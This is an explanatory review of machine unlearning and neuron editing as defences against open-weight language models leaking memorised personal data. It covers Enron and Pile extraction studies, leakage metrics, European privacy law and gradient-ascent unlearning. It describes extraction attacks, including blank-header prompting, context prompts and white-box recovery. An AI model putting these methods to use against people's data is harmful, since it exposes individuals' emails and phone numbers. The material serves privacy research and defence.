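# Machine unlearning and neuron editing as privacy defences for open-source language models

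## How personal information gets into a model, and what changes when the weights are public

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen information from a machine-learning model after training, and one of its uses is to protect privacy. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text. That text includes the names, email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers of people who mostly do not know their details are there. The finished model retains some of these strings, and a suitable prompt makes it reproduce them exactly. Neuron editing is a related technique that targets the same strings by altering a small number of the model's internal units. Both techniques matter most for models that anyone can download, because a developer who has published a model has few other ways to protect those people.

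### How training stores a phone number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. It writes by picking a token, appending it and repeating. As Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, developers first train such a model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it, with far less data, for particular tasks. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, so that the true token becomes more probable. For a passage of tokens x₁ … xₙ, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

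L = − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Training uses the same loss formula for a rule of grammar and a stranger's phone number. On most text, the model can lower the loss by learning general patterns, such as what follows "the capital of France is" in thousands of documents. No general pattern predicts the digits after "you can reach Maria on", so the loss there falls only if the weights encode those particular digits in that context. A large network has the capacity for a great many such special cases. Each further copy of the string pushes the weights in the same direction, so repetition strengthens memorisation.

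Researchers call the result memorisation, meaning that a suitable prompt makes the model reproduce specific training text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a common refinement from earlier work, in which a model has "k-eidetically" memorised a string if someone can extract the string from it and the string occurs in at most k training examples. The number of examples matters for privacy because someone whose name and phone number appeared together in only two documents could reasonably have expected them to stay obscure, whereas reproducing an everyday word that appears in a huge number of documents harms nobody.

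### Enron, the Pile and the need for open training data

Much of the evidence comes from the Enron corpus, a set of several hundred thousand emails between employees of the Enron Corporation, which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released during its investigation of the firm. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of memorisation, pointed out that many users had put highly sensitive details in these emails, including social security and credit card numbers. The corpus later became one of the 22 parts of the Pile, a public training collection of roughly 800 gigabytes. Three families of downloadable models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, were trained on the Pile, and many studies use them.

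The Pile contains a lot of personal information besides the Enron mail. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran pattern detectors over the whole dataset and checked a sample of the hits by hand. Extrapolating from that sample, they estimate that the dataset contains about 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses, 4.4 million of IP addresses and 300,000 of North American phone numbers.

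Researchers keep returning to these models mainly because having the training text lets them tell a leak from an invention. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) sent 5,000 prompts of the type "please send an email to" to GPT-Neo 1.3B. An average run produced 1,632 different strings in the format of an email address, and 27 of them matched addresses in the Enron part of the training data. The training text also supplies the passages that come before each address, which make the strongest prompts.

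Few models come in several sizes with saved intermediate versions and open training data. Subramani and colleagues chose Pythia because it had all three. OLMo does too, but its developers had already filtered personal information out of the corpus. The drawback is that the best-documented models are old and small by current standards.

### How much comes out

Subramani and colleagues took 483 hand-checked items from the Pile and gave each Pythia model up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item. The model then continued the text by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced just under 20% of the email addresses, the highest rate for any type of item, and about 3% of the ordinary phone numbers.

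An attacker doesn't need the original text to extract email addresses from a model. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with a blank email header 5,000 times, sampling a new continuation each time. An average run produced 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails. Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, the number of addresses extracted with blank headers rose from 6 at 160 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion. These counts are lower bounds because the team checked only for addresses in the Enron emails, not in the rest of the Pile.

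The same team sorted every Enron address and phone number by how often it occurs in the training data, then counted how many appeared in the output of at least one of 63 runs across seven models.

| Occurrences in training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
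| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The string most typically leaked is an address in a signature line that is copied into every reply. The phone column starts higher than the email column and stays flat up to five occurrences. This may reflect lucky guesses more than memorisation, because numbers at one company tend to share their leading digits, so a model that produces the right prefix will sometimes produce a real extension. The table also shows that the rarely repeated strings that worry privacy researchers most are the least likely to surface. This is only partly reassuring, because the prompts were untargeted, and a better prompt may still extract a string that did not appear in any of the 63 runs.

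Newer models also leak personal information. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted models with 200 tokens of original context from the web-page portion of the Pile. GPT-J completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses correctly, and Qwen2.5 7B, a later multilingual model of similar size, completed 328. Qwen's developer has not disclosed its training data, so the lower figure could mean weaker memorisation or less exposure to these pages.

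### Recalling a string and connecting it with a person

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was the first paper to distinguish between a model that completes a passage from its training data with an address and one that produces the address when given the owner's name. In the paper's terms, a model has *memorised* an item if some sequence from its training data makes the model output the item under greedy decoding. It can *associate* the item with its owner if an attacker without access to the training data can write a prompt, usually containing the owner's name, that does the same.

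Researchers tested two kinds of prompt on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron mail. They left out addresses at enron.com because nearly all of those follow the pattern first name, dot, last name, so a model could guess them without having memorised them. When prompted with 200 tokens of the original context, GPT-Neo 2.7B got 8.8% of the addresses right. When prompted with "the email address of [name] is", it got one of the 3,238 right.

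One name-based prompt did better. It placed "Original Message", the line that opens a forwarded message, and the label "From:" before the name and "[mailto:", and it yielded 40 addresses, or 1.24%. Without the added words, the prompt yielded none. Those words contain no information about the person and only make the prompt look more like the training text, which suggests that the model was continuing a stored sequence, not looking anyone up.

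Later work found similar results. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) extracted 537 of 3,333 email addresses from GPT-J using the original context as a prompt, but at most 68 using a name. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models associate related items well when they are common knowledge, but markedly worse when they come from email data. This makes the stored sequence a more promising target for a defence than the link between a name and an address.

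Huang and colleagues concluded that the danger to any particular person was low, since an attacker who already has the surrounding text can read the address there. That reasoning applies to an attacker looking for one person's address, but not to one who will take any real address. GPT-J produced 374 addresses when prompted with the blank headers, compared with 413 when prompted with the opening words of genuine training emails.

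A more radical objection is that much apparent memorisation is really the model working out the answer from clues in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that the text before an email address often contains the owner's name and employer, which make the address easy to guess. They measured how much of each target string already appeared in the prompt, as the longest shared run of characters divided by the target's length. For a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, the average overlap was 0.90 for addresses it completed correctly and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the team kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the model got almost none right. At a given overlap, it also completed addresses that had never been in its training data about as often as those that had. A repeat with GPT-J and the Enron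 emails showed the same tendency but a smaller gap, with average overlaps of 0.77 for correct completions and 0.55 for incorrect ones.

This is a fair criticism of raw leak counts, but it does not rule out memorisation in the models trained on the Pile. A blank header contains no name to copy from. When Huang and colleagues ran their best name prompt on Enron addresses that were absent from the training text, accuracy fell from 1.24% to 0.19%. Nazare and colleagues reworded the original English passages while keeping their meaning, and extraction of email addresses and Twitter handles dropped to between a quarter and a third. A reworded passage should still offer most of the same clues, so most of the drop must come from losing the exact wording. Still, a person could work out some share of the addresses on any "leaked" list without the model, and no change to a model will make those private.

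### What a neuron is

The methods in later sections alter specific parts of a transformer, the network design behind all the models named so far. For each token in its input, a transformer maintains a hidden vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to it. An attention block adds information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector at the end of "you can reach Maria on" comes to reflect that the sentence concerns Maria. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds its own result. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after the last layer is therefore a running sum:

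final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

Researchers call this sum the residual stream and can use it to measure how much each block contributed to a given output. Ruzzetti and colleagues did this for memorised email addresses. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two kinds of block contributed about equally in the lower layers, while the feed-forward blocks contributed more in the higher layers.

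A feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. The first matrix turns the incoming vector x into a list of activations, a = f(W₁x), and the second turns the activations into the output, h = W₂a. Writing n₁, n₂ and so on for the columns of the second matrix gives

h = a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + … + aₘnₘ

Each term of this sum comes from one neuron. Neuron j has an activation aⱼ, which changes with the input, and a column of output weights nⱼ, which stays fixed after training. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), whose method *REVS* edits these columns, use "neuron" to mean the column itself.

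In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed reading the feed-forward block as a memory of keys and values. Each row of the first matrix is a key, a pattern that an input may match. A good match produces a large activation, and the block then adds the corresponding value, the column nⱼ, to the running sum. On this reading, a memorised phone number would sit in neurons whose keys match its usual context and whose values make its digits more likely. This interpretation is useful because it suggests two ways to intervene, setting the activation to zero or rewriting the column.

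The model's unembedding matrix, U, can show which tokens a column favours. At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the final hidden vector by U to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied U to hidden vectors from the middle of the stack, a technique now known as the logit lens. Since all layers add to the same sum, the scores are often meaningful long before the last layer, and they show which tokens the model ranks highest so far. U can also be applied to a single neuron's column, nⱼ. If Unⱼ ranks the token "miller" near the top, then neuron j pushes the output towards "miller" whenever its activation is large and positive.

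### Hosted models and published weights

Customers of a hosted model see none of this machinery. The company runs the model on its own computers, and users only send and receive text, which Miranda and colleagues call black-box access. The host can put a second program between the model and the user, such as the module Huang and colleagues suggested, which checks each answer for personal information and masks it or refuses to answer. The host can also keep logs, in which an account that submits 5,000 blank email headers would stand out. If a leak is discovered, the host can replace the model for everybody overnight.

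An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and retrain. People often call such models open-source, although strictly that term also requires open code and training data. Once the parameters are public, none of the host's controls apply to people running their own copies. They can leave out filters, which are separate software, and no host sees their prompts. Makhlouf and colleagues needed only two graphics cards and 45.5 hours of computing time to generate all 315,000 outputs of their extraction study. Releasing a corrected version does not change the copies people have already downloaded, even if the law requires the publisher to erase the data.

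That attack used only the model's output. Every user of an open-weight model has white-box access, so they can also read hidden vectors with the logit lens, fine-tune the model on new text (which can bring removed information back), compress it by storing its weights at lower precision, and share the result. A defence for an open-weight model has to be built into the weights and withstand all of this.

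Subramani and colleagues urge developers to clean the text before training instead, but their own figures show how hard this is. Their detector flagged almost 1.3 million strings in the Pile as phone numbers without a country code, and they estimate that only about 278,000 of them really were phone numbers. Cleaning the data for an existing model also means retraining it from the start, which is usually far too expensive for large models.

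Researchers have tried two ways to remove private text from a trained model. Objective-based unlearning trains the model further on a loss designed to erase that text while preserving the model's other abilities. Neuron editing looks for the neurons that contribute most to the private text and switches them off or rewrites their weights, without general retraining.

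## What counts as removal, and how it is measured

Researchers use three standards to judge whether either approach has removed private text from a model. The weakest is suppression, which means the model no longer outputs a phone number, for example, when people prompt it in ordinary ways. Resistance to extraction is stricter and requires that no practical attack recovers the number. For an open-weight model, these attacks include reading the weights and training them further. The strictest standard is equivalence to retraining, which a model meets if nobody can tell it from one whose training text never contained the number.

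Training a model to answer "I can't share that" suppresses private information but may not remove it. The model's weights may still favour the correct digits of a private number once someone gets past the refusal. Making the model equivalent to one retrained without the data is much harder, and even then it may still produce the information, because a model that never saw a particular enron.com address could often guess it from the owner's name.

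For this reason, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate terms: "untraining" reverses the effect of having trained on particular examples, while "unlearning" removes everything the examples represent, such as a dangerous skill. The paper classes an individual's deletion request as untraining. Under this definition, a treated model may still produce a guessable address, as long as it does so no more often than a retrained model would.

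### Retraining, in whole or in part

Exact unlearning means producing the model that training without the forget set would have produced. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and S the forget set, the developer has the model A(D) and wants A(D∖S). The direct way to get it is to delete S and retrain from scratch. The retrained model doesn't need to be tested for traces of S, because S was never in its training data and so cannot have influenced its weights.

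Apart from the cost, the difficulty is finding all of S. Experts at a 2025 meeting, summarised in *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), pointed out that people write the same postal address in many ways. Any version that the search misses stays in the new model's training data.

Sharded retraining takes less computation than retraining the whole model, and the best-known scheme is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). As *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes it, the developer splits the training data into N shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' outputs to answer a user's query. To honour a deletion request, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the data, which takes roughly 1/N of the computation of full retraining. Saving checkpoints during training reduces this further, because retraining can restart from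 the last checkpoint saved before the model saw the deleted text.

Liu likes such schemes mainly because "the algorithm is the proof", meaning that the design itself shows which parts of the system the data could have touched. But large language models get much of their ability from training one big network on a great deal of text, and sharding loses that benefit. A developer also has to adopt the scheme before training. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3 405B as an example of one that nobody can now convert.

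Personal information raises a further problem, because the strings that leak most are those with many copies. If 50 copies of an email signature fall at random into ten shards, there is about a 95% chance that every shard gets at least one. The developer then has to retrain all ten models and saves nothing. Grouping the copies in one shard would help, but the developer would have to find them first.

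### The (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and tries to end up close to the retrained one. The usual formal definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, makes "close" precise. Let U be the model that the unlearning procedure produces. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

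Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

The definition uses probabilities because training is random. Two runs on the same data, with different starting weights or a different order of examples, give slightly different models. The set R stands for any test that an attacker might apply. For example, R could be all the models that a test flags, after inspecting their weights, as having seen Maria's number. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a test that flags 10% of retrained models must flag between 9.0% and 11.1% of unlearned ones, which makes it nearly useless as evidence. With ε = 3, the permitted factor is 20 and the guarantee is weak. The term δ allows the probabilities to exceed the bound by a small amount.

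Since R can be any set of weights, the definition covers white-box attacks as well as prompting. It does not cover an attacker who has kept the original model and compares it with the new one. This comparison can leak the deleted data even after exact unlearning.

It is hard to prove that a method satisfies the inequalities for language models. Existing proofs mostly concern models that sort inputs into categories, and Liu notes that many hold only for convex losses, a mathematically simple class that excludes deep networks. Measuring closeness directly also takes a lot of computation. In a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, entrants produced 512 unlearned copies of a small image classifier, and the organisers compared them with 512 retrained copies, a number that would be unaffordable for a large language model. On the organisers' scale, where higher was better,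 retraining scored about 0.19, the winner about 0.12 and a simple method that reverses training on the forget set about 0.06.

Different datasets can also produce identical weights, so an auditor cannot confirm from the weights alone that a company deleted data. In Liu's simplest example, a line is fitted to points that already lie on it, and removing one point does not change the line.

### Differential privacy

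Differential privacy avoids the need for later deletion by limiting how much any one example can affect the trained model. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if A(D) and A(D′) satisfy the pair of inequalities above for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single example. The model is then about as close to the one trained without Maria's record as (ε, δ)-unlearning requires. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that if Maria asks for deletion, the developer can satisfy that definition without changing the model.

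At each training step, the standard procedure computes a separate gradient for every example, which is the direction and distance that the example would move the weights, and shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit. It then adds enough random noise to hide a contribution as large as that limit. The protection has to operate during training because an ordinary training run doesn't limit how far one example can move the weights. Without that limit, nobody knows afterwards how much noise would hide the example's influence, and an amount certain to be enough would probably make the model unusable.

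The guarantee applies to each example separately, and it weakens quickly when the same information appears in several. For k records, the standard bound grows from ε to kε. With ε = 1, one document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. For 50 documents that share a signature, that limit rises to e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, which is effectively no guarantee. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered more than a quarter of the strings that had 50 or more copies. To protect such strings, a developer would have to remove duplicates first or treat everything about one person as a single example.

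Liu also notes that handling each example's gradient separately takes a lot of memory, and that the noise reduces accuracy. In 2024 he considered differentially private fine-tuning of large models feasible, but not pre-training. Differentially private training cannot protect a model that is already public.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" by the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The grounds include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and data that the controller no longer needs, and there are exceptions, for instance for freedom of expression and legal claims. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the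 cost, to tell others who process the data about the erasure request. This provision could matter a great deal to publishers of open-weight models, but the article does not mention models or weights, and Bogen and colleagues stress that its application to them is still disputed.

A model falls outside the GDPR altogether if it is anonymous. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, whose task is to ensure that the law applies consistently across Europe, rejected the idea that trained models are always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions for every person in its training data:

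- the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model is insignificant;
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant.

Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. They may also expect more testing of a publicly available model than of one that only employees can reach. This is the standard of resistance to extraction, with the attacker's resources judged case by case. It differs from equivalence to retraining, because a model that retains traces of a number could still be anonymous if nobody can practically recover the number. A retrained model could also fail the standard because of text that nobody asked to delete.

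If a developer trains a model on unlawfully processed data but then anonymises the model well enough to meet the test, the board considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use.

The EDPB returned to the subject in July 2026 with its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft was open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). It incorporates the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. This offers little help to developers who publish weights, because the assessment of whether data is anonymous has to cover everyone who may receive it, including criminals and foreign intelligence agencies.

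Under the draft, a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures, so a licence clause that forbids users to extract personal data would not make an open-weight model anonymous. Data can also lose its anonymous status under the draft as attacks improve. The controller then again becomes accountable for processing it, even though downloaded copies of the model can no longer be recalled. The draft expressly gives no guidance on duties to erase original data, so it does not settle how Article 17 applies to weights.

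In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, adding an organisation-by-organisation test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. California is firmer about models. Since January 2025 its consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

### Is unlearning the right tool?

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two aims, removing the influence of training data and suppressing outputs, and that achieving one does not ensure the other. A developer can delete a phone number from the training data, retrain the model, and still have it generate the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model may also infer someone's health condition from a few public facts supplied by a user, using what it learned about similar people. Conversely, a model that does not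 output the data may still contain it, which matters if the legal complaint was that the company trained on it. They add that attempts at either aim tend to damage related knowledge, and that no method controls what people do with a model's answers.

This argument clearly applies to inferred traits and guessable addresses, but it is weaker for memorised strings of random digits. A retrained model that generates seven random digits has one chance in ten million of producing a particular number, and even then nothing connects the number with its owner. Removing such strings would therefore achieve most of the suppression anyone could want. But removal is difficult to achieve, and Bogen and colleagues classify further training and model editing, the two approaches considered here, as forms of output suppression rather than removal.

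In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead sort the methods by what they are intended to do. They count reversed training as an attempt at removal and the methods that locate and prune parameters as suppression, but they discuss evidence that many attempts at removal only achieve suppression.

Defenders of unlearning mostly accept these limits and claim less for it. Eleni Triantafillou, who also co-wrote the critique, and her colleagues respond to the charge of vagueness by defining unlearning separately for each goal, so that a method fails only if it misses the goal it was built for. *Forget Me Not?*, by the legal scholars Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, defends unlearning as a partial remedy to use alongside data minimisation, differential privacy and oversight. It suggests that providers use exact or certified methods for legally significant requests, and lighter filters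 and prompts for everyday safety.

That plan is reasonable for a hosted model. Gray and Smith report that in mid-2025 their experts knew of no developers who routinely used exact or approximate unlearning, and that most developers relied on filters. Filters can make imperfect unlearning acceptable in a hosted model, but users of an open-weight model can leave them out, and that is where people most need the two defences to work together.

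### Measures of leakage

Without a proof or a retrained copy, researchers have to judge a treated model by measuring how highly it ranks the private string or how much of the string it reproduces.

*The Secret Sharer* introduced exposure for strings with a known format, such as phone numbers. The tester lists all N possible strings, sorts them by the probability that the model gives each one, and notes the rank r of the true one:

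exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

Each extra point of exposure halves the rank, so an attacker who works down the list needs half as many guesses. In one neuron-editing experiment, exposure fell from 15.74 to 9.78. With ten million candidates, log₂ N is 23.25, so the rank went from about 180 (log₂ r = 7.51) to about 11,000 (log₂ r = 13.47), and the attacker needs roughly sixty times as many guesses. But a number the model had learned nothing about would typically rank around five million, with an exposure near 1.

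An exposure of 11 doesn't prove that the model still stores the whole seven-digit number. If the model had learned only the first three digits, the 10,000 candidates that start with them would fill the top of the ranking, and the true number would lie around rank 5,000, which also gives an exposure of 11. To distinguish a leftover memory from a familiar prefix, the tester needs the exposure of the same number in a model that was not trained on it.

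For names, which have no neat list of candidates, researchers use the mean reciprocal rank. If the name has n tokens and the model ranks the correct token at position rᵢ when it reaches token i,

MRR = (1/n) · (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

A three-token name with ranks 1, 2 and 10 scores 0.53. A perfect score is 1, and the top few ranks dominate the result.

Three further measures apply to any passage x₁ … x_T. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model would choose correctly, given the true text up to that point:

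MA = (number of positions t from 2 to T where the model's top choice is x_t) / (T − 1)

It is lenient towards the model, since the tester corrects every mistake before asking for the next token. Extraction likelihood removes this help. For each starting point, the model continues the passage on its own, and the tester computes the share of n-token sequences in its continuation that also occur in the true remainder:

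ELₙ = average, over t from 1 to T − n, of overlapₙ(model's continuation of x₁ … x_t, true remainder)

With n = 10, a continuation scores only if it reproduces at least ten tokens in a row. Extraction strength measures how little text sets off a complete recital. If k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model produces all the rest exactly,

ES = 1 − k/T

A 40-token signature that the model completes from its first ten tokens has an extraction strength of 0.75.

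With greedy decoding, all three measures depend only on the model's first choice. If a treatment moves each correct digit from first place to second, the measures fall close to zero, but an attacker who samples a few thousand outputs may still get the number. Exposure would reveal this. None of the measures covers the hidden layers, where the string may still be readable after it stops appearing in the output.

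Membership inference addresses a different question, whether a given passage was in the training data at all. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the passage and guesses "yes" if the loss is low. Testers commonly report the area under the curve:

AUC = probability that a random training passage gets a lower loss than a random unseen one

A membership inference score of 0.5 is chance level. A score far below 0.5 after unlearning is also a problem, because an unusually high loss on the forget set identifies it as clearly as an unusually low one would. Triantafillou and colleagues regard membership inference as a proper test for deletion requests but not for concept removal, since a model can lose all trace of the listed examples and still keep the skill they illustrate.

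### Utility and benchmarks

A model that outputs only gibberish leaks nothing, so every measure of leakage needs a measure of utility beside it. The most common is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(L / n)

where L is the training loss on a passage of n tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers compare perplexity before and after treatment on ordinary text, and usually add tests of knowledge and reasoning.

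Benchmarks combine such measures with a fixed task. TOFU (2024) has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The tester fine-tunes a model on all of them, then tries to remove the answers about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the model sees these authors only in fine-tuning, the tester needs little compute to produce the right model for comparison, one fine-tuned without the authors to be removed. TOFU's forget quality score uses a statistical test to check whether the two models give correct answers similar probabilities relative to wrong ones. The score comes closer than most tests to measuring equivalence to retraining, though only for outputs. But a biography learned in a brief fine-tuning run is not much like a signature that appeared hundreds of times in pre-training data.

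MUSE uses real text, news articles and the Harry Potter books, and has six criteria. The treated model should not recite the text, answer questions about it or betray through membership inference that it was in the training data, and it should stay useful. The method should also cope with large forget sets and with one request after another. For the privacy criterion, MUSE compares the treated model with a retrained one:

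privacy leakage = (AUC of treated model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

The ideal score is zero. Triantafillou and colleagues question whether every method should have to pass all of these tests. Someone who wants a phone number removed needs the model to stop outputting it and to give no sign that it was ever in the training data, whereas a publisher may care mainly about whether the model reproduces its text.

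OpenUnlearning, a software suite from 2025, runs TOFU, MUSE and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge called WMDP in one framework, which makes results from different papers comparable. Its developers also tested whether each measure detects knowledge known to be present and stays reliable when someone tampers with the model.

Thaker and colleagues argued in a position paper, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, that better scoring does not help if the tasks are too easy. They made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks, such as putting a question about removed material and one about retained material into the same prompt. In some cases the supposedly removed information was still accessible, and in others the model had lost far more of the knowledge it was meant to keep than the original score indicated. They also warned that vague targets let developers tune a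 method to the test questions.

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) show that a utility score based on general text can miss damage to related knowledge. They ran 12 methods on up to four models and tested the results on the forget set, general text, and neighbouring text that the model was supposed to keep. When one method, RMU, removed hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity on Wikipedia text did not change. But it rose by a factor of about 10,000 on the forget set and about 100 on harmless text from the same fields. For personal information, the corresponding check would be whether a model that has lost one employee's phone number can still handle the rest of the company's correspondence.

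## Unlearning by pushing down the probability of private text

The simplest form of objective-based unlearning, called gradient ascent, trains the model on the private text again but reverses every update, so that the text becomes less likely. It takes very little compute but easily ruins the model, and most later methods of this kind try to prevent the damage while keeping compute low.

### Reversed training

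Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were early to apply gradient ascent to private text in language models. They kept the ordinary training loss and flipped its sign, so that training on a forget passage x₁ … x_T minimises

L_ascent = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The experiments used GPT-Neo models of three sizes and a public collection of 15,000 excerpts from the Pile, each 200 tokens long and fairly easy to extract. Each run used 32 excerpts drawn at random, and the results are averages over five draws.

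Reversed training has no natural end point, so the team had to choose one. They measured memorisation accuracy and extraction likelihood (with n = 10) on 10,000 passages the model had never seen, and stopped unlearning once the forget passages scored no higher on either measure than the average unseen passage. For the largest model, the limits were 34.0% for memorisation accuracy and 5.5% for extraction likelihood.

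| GPT-Neo size | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Accuracy on nine benchmarks (%) | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

Removing the passages barely affected the largest model's performance, but the smallest model lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. The damage also depended on the kind of text. Removing eight Enron emails at a time from the 1.3-billion-parameter model reduced extraction likelihood to zero and lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.4 points, while removing eight patent excerpts lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Removing 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but removing the same passages in four batches of 32 did almost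 no harm.

Because the stopping rule uses averages, meeting it doesn't guarantee that the model has unlearned every private detail. A phone number might take up only ten of the 200 tokens in a passage, so the passage can meet the limit while the model still completes the number. The average across 32 passages can also meet the limit when one of them has not been unlearned.

Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, ran a test closer to a real leak. They trained two 125-million-parameter models, GPT-Neo and OPT (from a similar open-weight family), on 100,000 Enron emails for 15 passes, then applied gradient ascent to 128 of the emails. They gave each model the first ten tokens of each of those 128 emails and sampled ten continuations. The number of memorised emails fell from 20 to 9 in GPT-Neo and from 22 to 10 in OPT. Retraining brought both counts to zero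 but took about 14 hours, compared with under half a minute for gradient ascent. Further training on the other emails alone removed none of the 128, so a developer cannot rely on it to make the model forget them.

### Why the model collapses

The ascent loss has no lower limit because the logarithm of a probability has none. Cutting a number's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ makes no practical difference to its owner, but it lowers the loss by another 207 points, so training keeps pushing the probability down.

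The updates also don't shrink as the private text becomes less likely. The gradient with respect to a token's score is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, so the gradient shrinks as the model learns the token, whereas gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, so the gradient grows towards its maximum and stays there. A digit with p = 0.001 gets a gradient about a hundred times as large as a digit with p = 0.99, even though the model is already very unlikely to produce the first and almost certain to produce the second. The weights that produce these digits also help to produce other text, which deteriorates as the updates continue.

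In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the invented authors in TOFU. Utility quickly fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Forget quality, which measures similarity to a retrained model, rose briefly and then fell. When they removed 1%, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the peak would help, but they found no pattern in when it occurs.

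Gu and colleagues found that the gap between too little unlearning and too much can be narrow. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on questions about everyday physics, then had it unlearn 128 training examples. Exposure fell by only 0.14 and accuracy by 0.16 points. After a second round, which brought the total to 256 examples, exposure had fallen by 4.86 and accuracy by more than 10 points.

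### What the theory proves

There is some mathematical support for stopping early. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a single ascent step of the right size can work in linear models and in simple networks with two layers. They started from a known result about such models. After long enough training to separate two classes, the weights θ point approximately in the direction of a sum with one term per training example:

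θ ≈ λ₁y₁∇N(x₁) + … + λₘyₘ∇N(xₘ)

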